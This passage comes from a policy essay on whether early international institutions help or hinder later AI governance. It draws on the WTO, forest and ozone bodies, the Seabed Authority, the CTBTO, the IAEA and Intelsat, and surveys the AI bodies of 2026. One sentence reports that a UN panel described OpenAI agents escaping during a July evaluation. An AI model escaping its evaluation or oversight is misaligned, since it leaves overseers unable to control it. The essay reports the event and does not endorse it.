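Appointing judges by majority vote might not have saved the Appellate Body. The United States might have refused to join a WTO that could appoint judges over its objection, or it might have joined and later ignored the rulings. A large economy can ignore rulings because the worst penalty is that the winning country gets permission to raise trade barriers in return. Without a veto, the same quarrel might have ended in an American withdrawal. But the veto made obstruction easy, and it let the United States stop appeals for everyone,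 including governments that were happy with the judges.

The dispute was also about the judges' authority growing beyond what members had agreed to. Their formal powers hardly changed after 1995, but their interpretations accumulated, and each took effect almost automatically. Members could in principle correct a reading they disliked by amending the agreements or by adopting an official interpretation, which takes a three-quarters majority. To do so, the United States would have had to win over governments that benefited from the rulings it opposed, whereas it could block appointments alone. If a tribunal can develop the law quickly and its members can hardly ever revise it, the tribunal is likely to annoy a powerful member eventually, even if the judges are careful.

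### An AI arbitrator that displeases Washington

Suppose the founders of the imagined joint centre also gave it an AI arbitrator to settle disputes about what the training limit covers. The agreement doesn't mention computation used to generate artificial training data. The arbitrator rules that it counts, which puts a large American developer over the limit, and officials in Washington reply that they never agreed to that.

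An AI model has no term of office, but its operators must fix security flaws, replace hardware and eventually install a successor. If both governments have to approve each new version, Washington can reject the next one and wait. If the current version's certificate has an expiry date, the arbitrator would stop work on that date, much as the Appellate Body did. If it has none, an ageing system would keep judging evidence that had become easier to forge. Expiry dates pushed the Open Skies members to update their rules, but at the joint centre they would also give a dissatisfied government an easy way to shut down the arbitrator.

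Software could rule within days, which would remove some of the American complaints about the WTO. Others would be harder to answer. WTO judges rotated, so one group could depart from another's reading. A single model would probably treat similar disputes alike, and its first interpretation of a vague term could become the rule without a vote. A losing government with a copy of the model could resubmit the case many times in slightly different words and publish any contrary result. It could also object to the nationality of the company that trained the model. Judges can explain in public why they think they stayed within their mandate, and a model can produce an explanation too, but officials who distrust its ruling have little reason to trust its explanation of how the ruling was reached.

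Human review of the kind that Forethought sketches would make the AI arbitrator easier to accept. But if an appeal suspends the ruling, and both governments must approve the human reviewers, the loser can block the ruling by appealing and then refusing to approve any reviewers. WTO members can already block panel rulings in a similar way, by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members.

Software does have an advantage over judges here, because the founders could approve several arbitrators from different suppliers at the outset. Rejecting one successor would then not leave the post empty. A government that disliked the whole line of rulings could still object to every arbitrator at once, but it would be harder to present that as a complaint about one faulty system.

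The interim trade arrangement is of limited use as a model for the joint centre. Its participants could carry on without the United States because they still had one another. If one member of a two-member centre refused to take part, the other would have no partners left, so a fallback would have to bind Washington and Beijing before either had lost a case. They might agree at the start that human arbitrators, chosen by a named outsider if necessary, take over whenever the AI system is unavailable. Either government could still walk out, but it would have to do so openly, because withholding a signature every month would not stop cases from being decided.

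## Does an early body crowd out a better one?

After the United States paralysed the WTO Appellate Body, other governments set up an arbitration arrangement alongside it, so a broken body does not always prevent a replacement. Critics of pre-building worry more that a poor body may keep anyone from starting on a better one. This could happen in four ways.

### Four ways it could happen

A weak body can give governments an excuse not to do more. If voters ask what a government is doing about dangerous training runs, officials can point to a joint centre, even if its inspector has never examined a data centre, and the pressure on them then fades.

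An early body can also use up the expertise and political attention that a better one would need. Few people understand both arms control and large-scale AI training, and a centre that employed most of them would leave hardly anyone to design an alternative. Ministers have limited time and may not take part in a second set of talks.

The people who run a body, and the governments with influence in it, may resist new bodies that threaten their role. The joint centre's staff might argue that a proposed agency for taking readings from chips would duplicate their work. A body that fails in public can also discredit the next one, whose sponsors must first explain why theirs would do better.

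Each of these would leave traces, but each trace could have another cause.

| Mechanism | What one would observe if it were at work | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | Officials cite the existing body when they reject a stronger one, and campaigning drops after the founding | They would have refused anyway and wanted a polite reason |
| Drain | Money and experts move to the body, and other proposals stall for lack of people | Interest in the whole subject is falling |
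| Turf | Staff or members lobby against a newcomer, or insist on holding talks under the old body's rules | The newcomer really would duplicate work |
| Discredit | Opponents cite the earlier failure, and talks resume only after a long gap | The disagreement that broke the first body never went away |

### The UN Forum on Forests

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests and settled for non-binding principles. Two temporary UN panels then discussed forests for five years. In 2000 the UN set up a permanent Forum on Forests, open to all UN member states.

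Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who has attended UN environmental negotiations since 1999, asked in *Hostage to Norms* (2005) why so many governments that did not want a forest treaty still joined a forest body. He argued that governments feel bound by a norm of dealing with environmental problems together, so when an initiative fails, they create a hollow institution instead of walking away. He called some of these institutions "decoys", which states design to pre-empt real governance.

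In a podcast interview with Andrée and Katz-Rosene (*Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics*, 2021), Dimitrov said that governments with an empty institution can say "We don't need anything else", which neutralises pressure for meaningful policy and makes collective inaction look legitimate. His examples were the Forum on Forests and the Copenhagen Accord, a 2009 climate agreement.

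The forum's early record fits his description. The two panels had left it a long list of proposals for managing forests sustainably. By 2004 its secretariat found that most countries had not even decided whether to carry them out, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms*. The European Union had predicted that the forum's fifth session, in May 2005, would be a turning point. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, recorded that delegates talked for two weeks without agreeing on how to strengthen the forum or producing a ministerial statement.

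The 2005 session was also due to consider a binding legal framework for forests, because the UN had asked the forum to do so within five years. Delegates adopted four broad goals, including reversing the loss of forest cover. On the legal question, they agreed in principle to negotiate the terms of reference for a voluntary code at some future date, according to a history published by the Congo Basin Forest Partnership (CBFP, 2025). In 2007 the forum produced a non-binding instrument. The forum still meets, and no global forest treaty exists.

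This is good evidence that the forum was hollow for much of its life, but weaker evidence that it crowded anything out, because governments had rejected a treaty in Rio eight years before the forum existed. Countries with large forests, such as Malaysia, already objected then to outside control over their land.

Governments also kept working on forests elsewhere. European states opened talks on a binding forest treaty in 2011, but they broke down two years later. Climate negotiators set up a scheme to reward developing countries for reducing deforestation, and in 2023 the EU passed a law against importing goods grown on recently cleared land. If the existing body had given everyone a reason to stop, there should have been less of this activity.

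Dimitrov's argument also has a problem. If governments deliberately designed an empty body, they had already decided against a strong one, so the body hid their refusal rather than causing it. It could have crowded out a stronger body only if it weakened public pressure that would otherwise have changed some governments' minds. That may have happened, but it is hard to show because researchers would have to measure campaigns that faded or never began.

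His argument is stronger when applied to what officials do later. The joint centre's founders might sincerely want inspections, but their successors could still use the centre as an excuse to avoid them.

### Weak agreements that grew stronger

The best-known example on the other side concerns the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures". It set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone, because negotiators could not agree on any. They instead passed a resolution to continue the talks and aim for a protocol by 1987.

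They met that date with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. If members cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits apply to all members. Dimitrov himself counts the ozone agreements among the success stories, with almost perfect compliance.

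It is harder to say how much credit the Vienna Convention deserves. In May 1985, two months after its adoption, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring. This news would have increased the pressure for a treaty even without the convention. But the convention and its resolution probably saved negotiators time by giving them a place to meet, an agreed deadline and a shared set of scientific findings.

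The Montreal Protocol succeeded, but Cihon and colleagues note that it encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that do not harm ozone. No organisation had the authority to settle the conflict between ozone and climate policy. Governments agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons only in 2016, in the Kigali Amendment.

GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, also began modestly and deepened over time. In 1979 some of its members signed optional codes on matters such as subsidies and product standards. Most of those codes became binding on all members when governments founded the WTO in 1995. Cihon and colleagues describe GATT and many regional and sectoral trade treaties gradually merging into the WTO, but they add that this took decades, with long periods of inaction.

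But historians can also tell GATT's story as a case of crowding out. Its founders meant it to last only until the opening of an International Trade Organization, which would have had wider powers over employment, investment and business cartels. Fifty-three countries signed the organisation's charter in 1948, but the US Congress never approved it, and President Truman gave up on it in 1950. Since GATT was already lowering tariffs, American exporters had less reason to fight for the larger body. Opposition to the charter was strong anyway, so GATT may have made little difference. Even if it did block a better institution in 1948, it appears to have led to one in 1995, when the World Trade Organization opened.

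### Why examples cannot settle it

The Forum on Forests and the Vienna Convention also differed in how hard their problems were to solve. CFCs came from a small number of industries, so governments knew which companies to regulate and could fairly easily see whether other countries were doing the same. Dimitrov contrasts this with climate change, which comes from almost everything people do. Forests are closer to climate change in this respect. When a problem is difficult, governments tend to choose weak agreements and to struggle to replace them, so a weak body can precede a long delay without causing it.

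The examples are also lopsided, because historians can document a weak agreement that grew into a strong one but not a better body that was never created. Dimitrov's second example, the Copenhagen Accord, shows how much the choice of end date matters. In 2015 one could fairly have said that it had led to something better, the Paris climate agreement, in which nearly every government made a pledge. Dimitrov would probably not be persuaded, since he considers the Paris agreement's compliance rules even weaker than those of the Kyoto Protocol.

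In *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom examined environmental treaties that began with many members and weak duties, which their founders hoped to strengthen later. They found little evidence that this approach produced deeper cooperation than the alternatives. Their result gives reason not to assume that the ozone story is typical, though it doesn't show that the weak treaties prevented stronger ones.

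Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), classified international economic organisations by how active they were. She judged about 52% of them alive, 10% dead and 38% zombies, which carried on without making much progress towards their aims. The zombie share is the nearest thing to a base rate for bodies that survive without working. It suggests that a founder who expects an ineffective body to disappear quickly is too optimistic. Her figures do not show whether the zombies stopped anyone from building something better.

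A convincing test would compare how long governments took to reach a strong agreement on many problems of similar difficulty, some with an early weak body and some without. Such a sample would be hard to assemble because governments have set up an early body of some kind for most problems they care about.

### The AI bodies at the end of 2026

AI is now one of those problems. Five bodies matter most for this question, and none of them can inspect a company or enforce a rule against a government.

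The United Nations runs two AI coordination bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research on the risks and benefits of AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting, open to all UN members, where governments discuss the panel's findings. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, write that the first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and that the panel released a preliminary report there. They praise the panel, which is unsurprising because they work for an advocacy group that campaigned for one.

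The UN's AI panel has one advantage over the climate panel that inspired it. It can write plainly because governments do not approve its reports by consensus. It called the escape of OpenAI's agents during a July evaluation "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet", according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Governments do approve the climate panel's most important texts by consensus. Dimitrov recalled a 2007 meeting at which Saudi Arabia objected to a world map of future water supplies, and the map was left out after a day and a half of separate talks.

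The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, is a treaty-based organisation headquartered in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as independent and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. On 16 July, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Arab48, a news site, listed Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. Brunei, Togo, Sudan, Vietnam and Iran signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members.

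WAICO's broad aims include wider cooperation, easier access to AI technology, and safe and ethical use, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. In November Xinhua quoted a Chinese spokesman who promised to focus on practical help for the Global South. WAICO held its first summit in Beijing that month, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* quotes an Iranian official saying that some members welcomed the idea. Chinese officials were still describing the organisation as under construction, so it is too early to judge whether it is hollow.

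Government institutes that test AI models founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founder. Members compare testing methods and run joint tests. The network is not based on a treaty. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

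The Global Partnership on AI has the longest history. Cihon and colleagues recount that Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018, that the G7 group of rich democracies rejected it in 2019 after an American veto, and that negotiations moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Those talks led to the partnership, which began in June 2020 with the United States as a founding member. It funded expert projects on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI programme, and the merged body kept the partnership's name.

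| Body | Main task | Members | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses evidence | 40 experts, acting in a personal capacity | General Assembly resolution |
| Global Dialogue | Discusses policy | All UN members | General Assembly resolution |
| WAICO | Spreads access to AI; aligns policies and standards | 38 founding states, none of them Western | Treaty |
| Network of testing institutes | Develops and compares tests | 10 at its founding | None |
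| Global Partnership on AI | Studies policy and gives advice | 44 countries when it merged with the OECD's work | Informal partnership, hosted by the OECD |

### Rivals or a division of labour?

On paper, these bodies divide the work reasonably well. The panel assesses, the dialogue debates, the network tests, the OECD advises and WAICO spreads access. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch and called the organization a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reported that WAICO's agreement treats the UN as the central platform. Some states belong to both camps. Brazil and Serbia, for example, joined the Global Partnership years before they signed up to WAICO.

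Others see WAICO as a competitor. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* describes it as an attempt to build a parallel order outside Western influence. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* cites a report that observers view it as a rival to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains. China's ambassador in Washington nevertheless invited the United States to join WAICO before the November summit.

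Competition between bodies matters more on some subjects than others, and it does little harm when they are helping poorer countries. In July Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a UN network for training and exchange. These overlap with what WAICO offers, but Togo's government, for example, can accept help from both the UN and WAICO.

Neither WAICO nor the network of institutes was meant to do the joint centre's job, but they could still obstruct it, most plausibly by developing rival standards. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reported that Beijing wants WAICO members to coordinate their technical standards, while the network is developing its own methods. If the two groups settled on incompatible ways to measure the computation in a training run, the joint centre would have to choose between them, and each government would have companies, officials and allies invested in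 its own method.

There is little sign so far that the existing bodies serve as an excuse not to build something stronger. Calls for a stronger body increased after WAICO and the Global Dialogue began. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal, signed by 22 leaders, asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI crossed dangerous thresholds. Five days later Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, the same form of treaty as the Vienna Convention. Guterres made his own call in Bridgetown in November. But neither the United States nor China signed the September appeal, and Washington's stated objection is to global regulation itself, not to duplication.

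This evidence covers only a few months, and AI incidents kept public attention high throughout the autumn. An excuse becomes useful once that attention has moved on. The Forum on Forests was already five years old when its most important session failed.

Outsiders can't easily measure the drain on AI specialists' time, since no one publishes how many hours they spend in meetings. The number of venues is growing. Biometric Update reports that one study group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that writes technical standards, raised its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. Poorer countries have kept up better than one might fear in that group, where 29 of the 42 national delegations at the June meeting came from countries that borrow from the World Bank.

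### Several small bodies or one flagship

Cihon and colleagues give a reason to spread the risk across several bodies. If a single central institution fails, the whole effort fails with it, but several bodies would all have to fail at once to do the same harm. With several bodies, the first failure would also discredit less of the field.

Whether several small bodies are safer than one flagship depends on whether they do the same job. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI body has a 40% chance of failing and that their failures are independent. If five bodies all attempt the same task, there is about a 1% chance that they all fail. But if they divide the task so that the result needs all five, there is only about an 8% chance that everything works. Dividing the work saves money and avoids quarrels, but it removes the protection that having several bodies was supposed to give.

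Several bodies could also fail together, because the United States and China could withhold money from five as easily as from one. Each extra body gives governments another place to go when they dislike an answer. Cihon and colleagues describe states that move a subject to a powerless forum to placate their own citizens. They also note that leading AI firms joined an OECD expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

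Moving an issue to another forum can also produce stronger rules. In 1996 a weapons convention that worked by consensus produced only modest limits on landmines. Governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated their own treaty outside it and signed that treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, China and Russia stayed out, but most countries joined. Critics of lethal autonomous weapons have threatened to pursue a separate treaty too.

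Singapore's foreign minister sensibly distinguished between two institutions, one to write technical standards and another to verify compliance. Rival attempts at standards are useful, at least early on, because no one yet knows which tests of AI systems work well. Competition helps much less with verification between two hostile governments, since inspectors using different methods would produce different findings for Washington and Beijing to argue about. The case for several small bodies is therefore strongest while the tools are immature, and weakens at about the time an inspector becomes good enough to trust.

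Small bodies would then have to merge or give way, and judging by past cases, they would probably do so slowly. The trade agreements took almost half a century to come together in the WTO. The Global Partnership on AI merged into the OECD's programme after four years, but it was a partnership of experts with no inspectors, judges or treaty rights to give up.

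## What happened to bodies built before their technology or treaty was ready?

Like the new AI bodies, several earlier international bodies opened before they had much to do. Governments created the International Seabed Authority before anyone was mining the deep seabed, and they began building a network to monitor a nuclear test ban that has still not taken effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency received its main inspection task thirteen years after it was founded. Governments also agreed to run communications satellites jointly through Intelsat before any commercial satellite service existed.

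### The International Seabed Authority

Potato-sized lumps of rock called polymetallic nodules lie on the deep ocean floor and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1960s and 1970s, many companies and diplomats expected an industry to develop within a few years to mine them. After nine years of talks, governments adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. It declared the minerals under international waters the common heritage of mankind and provided for the International Seabed Authority to manage them.

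The negotiators wrote detailed commercial terms for an industry that did not exist. A company that wanted a mining site had to propose two and leave one for the Authority, whose own mining company, the Enterprise, could then work it. The applicant might also have to sell the Enterprise its technology. A formula tied total output to growth in world demand for nickel, to protect countries that mined it on land. Each contractor was to pay $1 million a year even before it produced anything.

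President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provided for an International Seabed Authority to govern deep-sea mining, and most industrial countries stayed out. Metal prices remained too low to pay for mining at depths of four kilometres or more, so the industry never appeared. In July 1994, four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a second agreement that overrode much of its section on seabed mining. They dropped the formula limiting output, the compulsory technology sales, the annual fee for miners and members' duty to pay for the first mine run by the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. They also agreed that the Authority's offices should grow only as its work required.

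The terms were therefore obsolete before the Authority opened, and governments took twelve years to get rid of them. The 1994 agreement offered the United States a guaranteed seat on the Authority's Council, but the Senate has never approved that agreement or the original convention, so the country remains outside the Authority. Governments could discard the old terms because nobody had built a mine under them, and the investments and habits that Arthur blamed for lock-in had not yet formed.

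The 1994 negotiators then set a deadline that was also a guess. A member that planned to sponsor a mining application could ask the Authority to finish its mining rules within two years. If the Authority missed the date, it would have to consider the application anyway. Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used this clause in 2021. As the deadline approached, the Council drafted a decision to accept applications from July 2023, according to TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor*. The Authority had no mining rules then and still has none.

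The Council has to adopt those rules by consensus. It approved no mining at its March 2026 meeting, and members still disagreed about how to share profits, who would be liable for damage and how to compensate for environmental harm, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). The secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, wanted the rules finished by the end of the year. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* quotes a campaigner for a moratorium who counted more than 30 open disagreements in the draft.

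Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported another delay to the mining rules after the Council met in July. The yearly assembly of all 172 members then ended without an agreement, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026), and members again postponed a review of the Authority's performance. More than 45 countries now support a moratorium on mining. The Authority does oversee exploration, and by July it had issued 31 contracts to 21 contractors, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

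Critics have long accused the Authority's secretariat of being too close to mining companies. In 2022 the New York Times reported that officials had given executives of the business that became The Metals Company data that helped them identify valuable sites reserved for developing countries. The Authority and the company said they had acted properly. In 2024, while the secretary-general, Michael Lodge, was seeking a third term, the newspaper reported accusations that he had misused the Authority's money, which he denied. Members elected Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, in his place that August.

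These are serious accusations, but they don't amount to capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The Authority has never approved a mine, which is what the companies most wanted from it, and The Metals Company has become impatient enough to seek approval elsewhere.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for deep-sea mining in international waters. They are using a 1980 law that Congress meant as an interim framework while governments finished the Law of the Sea talks, as Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) changed its rules so that a company can apply to explore and to mine at the same time. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to NOAA the next day, for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. Part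 of that area is already covered by exploration contracts that the firm's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries hold from the International Seabed Authority.

NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification would not allow mining to begin, because an environmental review and more public comments would follow, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the project. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that an American official nonetheless promised an industry conference in Japan a first commercial permit within 12 months. Conservation groups are already in court over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the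 same subsidiary, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

The Authority has opened an inquiry into whether contractors that use the American route are breaking their contracts. The Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries have sued it, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the suit as the first contentious case to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court set up under the convention. In November the United States sold its first seabed mining leases, off American Samoa, but the Authority has no jurisdiction over them because they lie in American waters. No company has yet begun commercial mining anywhere, according to Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre*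 (2026).

The Authority is the most awkward of the four cases for supporters of pre-building. Its members have had more than thirty years' head start on the industry, but they still have not finished the rules, and companies are close to mining. While nobody could mine, governments had little reason to compromise. The consensus rule let them put off the hardest questions, and scientists still know too little about the damage mining would do.

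The Authority still has some value. Companies that mine under American permits face legal risks largely because most of the world's governments agreed that the seabed belongs to everyone. According to Legal 500, such mining arguably breaks customary international law. If governments had waited for the industry to develop, the 1980 American law might now be the main set of rules for the Pacific seabed.

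### The nuclear test ban organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and provides for an organisation, the CTBTO, to check compliance. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

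In November 1996, without waiting for the treaty to take effect, the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build the treaty's monitoring system. The plan calls for 337 stations and laboratories, and about nine in ten now operate. Seismometers record ground shaking, underwater microphones and low-frequency sound detectors pick up sound in the oceans and the air, and samplers detect radioactive particles and gases. The commission sends the data to the signatories, which judge for themselves what caused each event.

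North Korea's six nuclear tests provide the best record of how well the network performs. In October 2006, when the commission had completed little more than half of the system, North Korea set off an explosion of less than one kiloton, smaller than the network was designed to detect. Twenty-two seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with the test. Seismic signals can show that an event was an explosion rather than an earthquake, but xenon is much better evidence that the explosion was nuclear.

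The network's coverage then improved. Sixty-one seismic stations recorded the 2009 test and 94 recorded the 2013 test. No station detected xenon after the 2009 test, but a Japanese station did about 55 days after the 2013 test. The network also recorded both tests in 2016 and the much larger one in September 2017.

This is a good record for an organisation that does not yet legally exist, but North Korea made the task easier by announcing every test and always using the same site, which analysts were already watching. The record is weaker evidence of how the organisation would handle a very small explosion that a government muffled in an underground cavern and denied. Other governments would then want on-site inspections, which the treaty does not allow until it takes effect.

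The negotiators listed the monitoring stations by country and location in a protocol to the treaty. Governments therefore knew what coverage they were agreeing to and could not reopen the argument each time the commission wanted to build a station. But the list is difficult to adjust while the treaty is not in force. Members could later change it by a fairly simple procedure, but the conference that would approve changes cannot meet until then, so the commission has had to treat adjustments to station sites as provisional.

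The same problem affects equipment. The protocol calls for gas detectors at 40 of the 80 radioactivity stations and leaves the decision on adding them to the other 40 to a conference of members that has never met. Listing a station also does not make its host cooperate. The commission did not certify its first station in China until 2016, and it has none in India, which rejected the treaty.

The requirement that 44 listed countries ratify the treaty has done far more harm, because a single missing ratification keeps the whole inspection system from starting, while a station in a poor location weakens the network only slightly. Several nuclear powers insisted on the list so that India, Israel and Pakistan could not stay outside while others were bound, but it gave each listed country a veto over the whole treaty.

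Members of the nuclear test ban treaty's preparatory commission have kept paying roughly $130 million a year, although the treaty is not in force. The United States pays its share of the monitoring but has refused since 2001 to pay for inspection preparations. Governments have also found other uses for the monitoring stations, which now supply data to tsunami warning centres and tracked radioactivity from the Fukushima accident in 2011. The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention provides no comparable service that finance ministries would miss if its funding were cut.

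The network's success owes a lot to work done before 1996. From 1976 an expert group in Geneva studied how countries could exchange seismic data, and it ran three large international trials between 1984 and the end of the treaty talks. So although the negotiators were early in building a system, its main method had already been tested. The Open Skies negotiators had the same advantage when they set their limit for cameras.

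### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) misjudged what it would do. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international bank of nuclear material, to which the nuclear powers would contribute uranium for other countries to use peacefully. When the agency opened in 1957, its statute also let it inspect the projects it supplied, to check that nobody turned the material into weapons. The bank was little used, because governments with uranium to spare preferred to sell it directly and set their own conditions. In its first decade the agency mostly trained scientists, spread technical knowledge and developed inspection methods on a modest number of reactors.

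The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their nuclear material. The agency already had a governing board, legal standing, laboratories and some experienced inspectors, so governments did not need to create an inspectorate. A committee drew up a model agreement for the new inspections in about a year.

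Another early body, Western Europe's nuclear organisation Euratom, complicated the handover. It was also founded in 1957, and its members did not want a second set of inspectors to replace the first. Negotiators eventually let the two organisations share the work, but Euratom's members without nuclear weapons did not finish joining the treaty until 1975. Critics of building bodies early expect this kind of turf dispute, although this one caused a delay of a few years and did not block the treaty.

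A more dangerous weakness of the model agreement was that it gave inspectors little means of finding a secret plant. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried about their commercial secrets, so the committee limited routine inspections to agreed points at sites that governments had declared. Inspectors could check there whether declared material had gone missing.

Iraq exploited that gap. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and reported no problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large weapons programme. Iraqi scientists had done part of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not been entitled to see.

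The agency's board responded in 1992 by confirming that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. In 1997, after 26 years under the old limits, it approved the Additional Protocol, which provides for more information, short-notice access and environmental samples. Each government must accept the protocol separately, and some, including Brazil, have long declined. Even with better rules, the agency needed outside information to know where to look. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the agency inspected and found violations.

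The agency's rules still adapted more than those of many treaty bodies. Wasil and colleagues describe a board of 35 governments, with 13 places for countries that have advanced nuclear technology. The board decides most questions by majority vote, so no single government could keep the 1971 rules in place after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. But the agency cannot punish anyone and can only report to its members and the Security Council.

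The founders of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, also copied much of the agency's structure. This is the best of the four cases for supporters of pre-building. Governments had an inspectorate ready when a demanding treaty arrived, even though they had founded it for a different purpose. But its 1957 purpose was broad enough to cover the new task, and the agency had thirteen quiet years in which mistakes mattered little.

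### Intelsat

On 20 August 1964, eleven countries signed interim agreements to build a worldwide satellite telephone and television system. The day before, NASA had launched the first geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator. Engineers were still debating whether a global system should use a few satellites in geostationary orbit or many more in lower orbits.

The founders of Intelsat left the design of the satellite system to an interim committee and gave each country votes in proportion to its investment. They required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969.

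The interim terms strongly favoured the United States, which had the technology. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose in 1962, started with 61% of the investment, and its share could not fall below half. It also managed the system. Other members had some protection because important decisions needed a few of their votes as well as Comsat's. European governments complained that American firms won most of the contracts, but they could not have built the system without those firms.

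Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, began commercial service in 1965. Intelsat had more than 60 member countries when talks on its permanent agreements opened in February 1969. By that July its system covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans, in time to carry pictures of the first Moon landing around much of the world.

Intelsat's founders had hoped to have permanent agreements in force by 1970, but governments did not sign them until August 1971, and they took effect in February 1973. Each member's share then depended on how much it used the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the board's votes. An international staff took over management from Comsat in stages during the 1970s.

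Intelsat's interim arrangement therefore did what its founders intended, but three years late. The deadline mattered because it forced Comsat to renegotiate after the other members had grown in number and gained traffic and expertise. Five years of operation had also shown what the satellites cost and how much each country used them, so those members could argue from experience.

The permanent agreement protected Intelsat from competition. Members had to consult it before setting up a separate international system, to avoid causing it "significant economic harm". Private rivals began to establish themselves only in the 1980s, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. The Soviet Union had stayed out of Intelsat and started its own system, Intersputnik.

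The comparison with Intelsat makes the joint centre look more promising than it should. Intelsat's satellites earned money, every member could tell whether a telephone call went through, and no member gained by making the system fail. An inspector for AI training runs would earn no money, its errors could go unnoticed for years, and a government that wanted to cheat would prefer that it did its job badly.

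### How often international organisations fail

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) lists 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 (39%) were dead by 2015. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. An organisation counted as dead if governments had dissolved, merged or replaced it, if its treaty had expired, or if it had shown no sign of activity for more than ten years.

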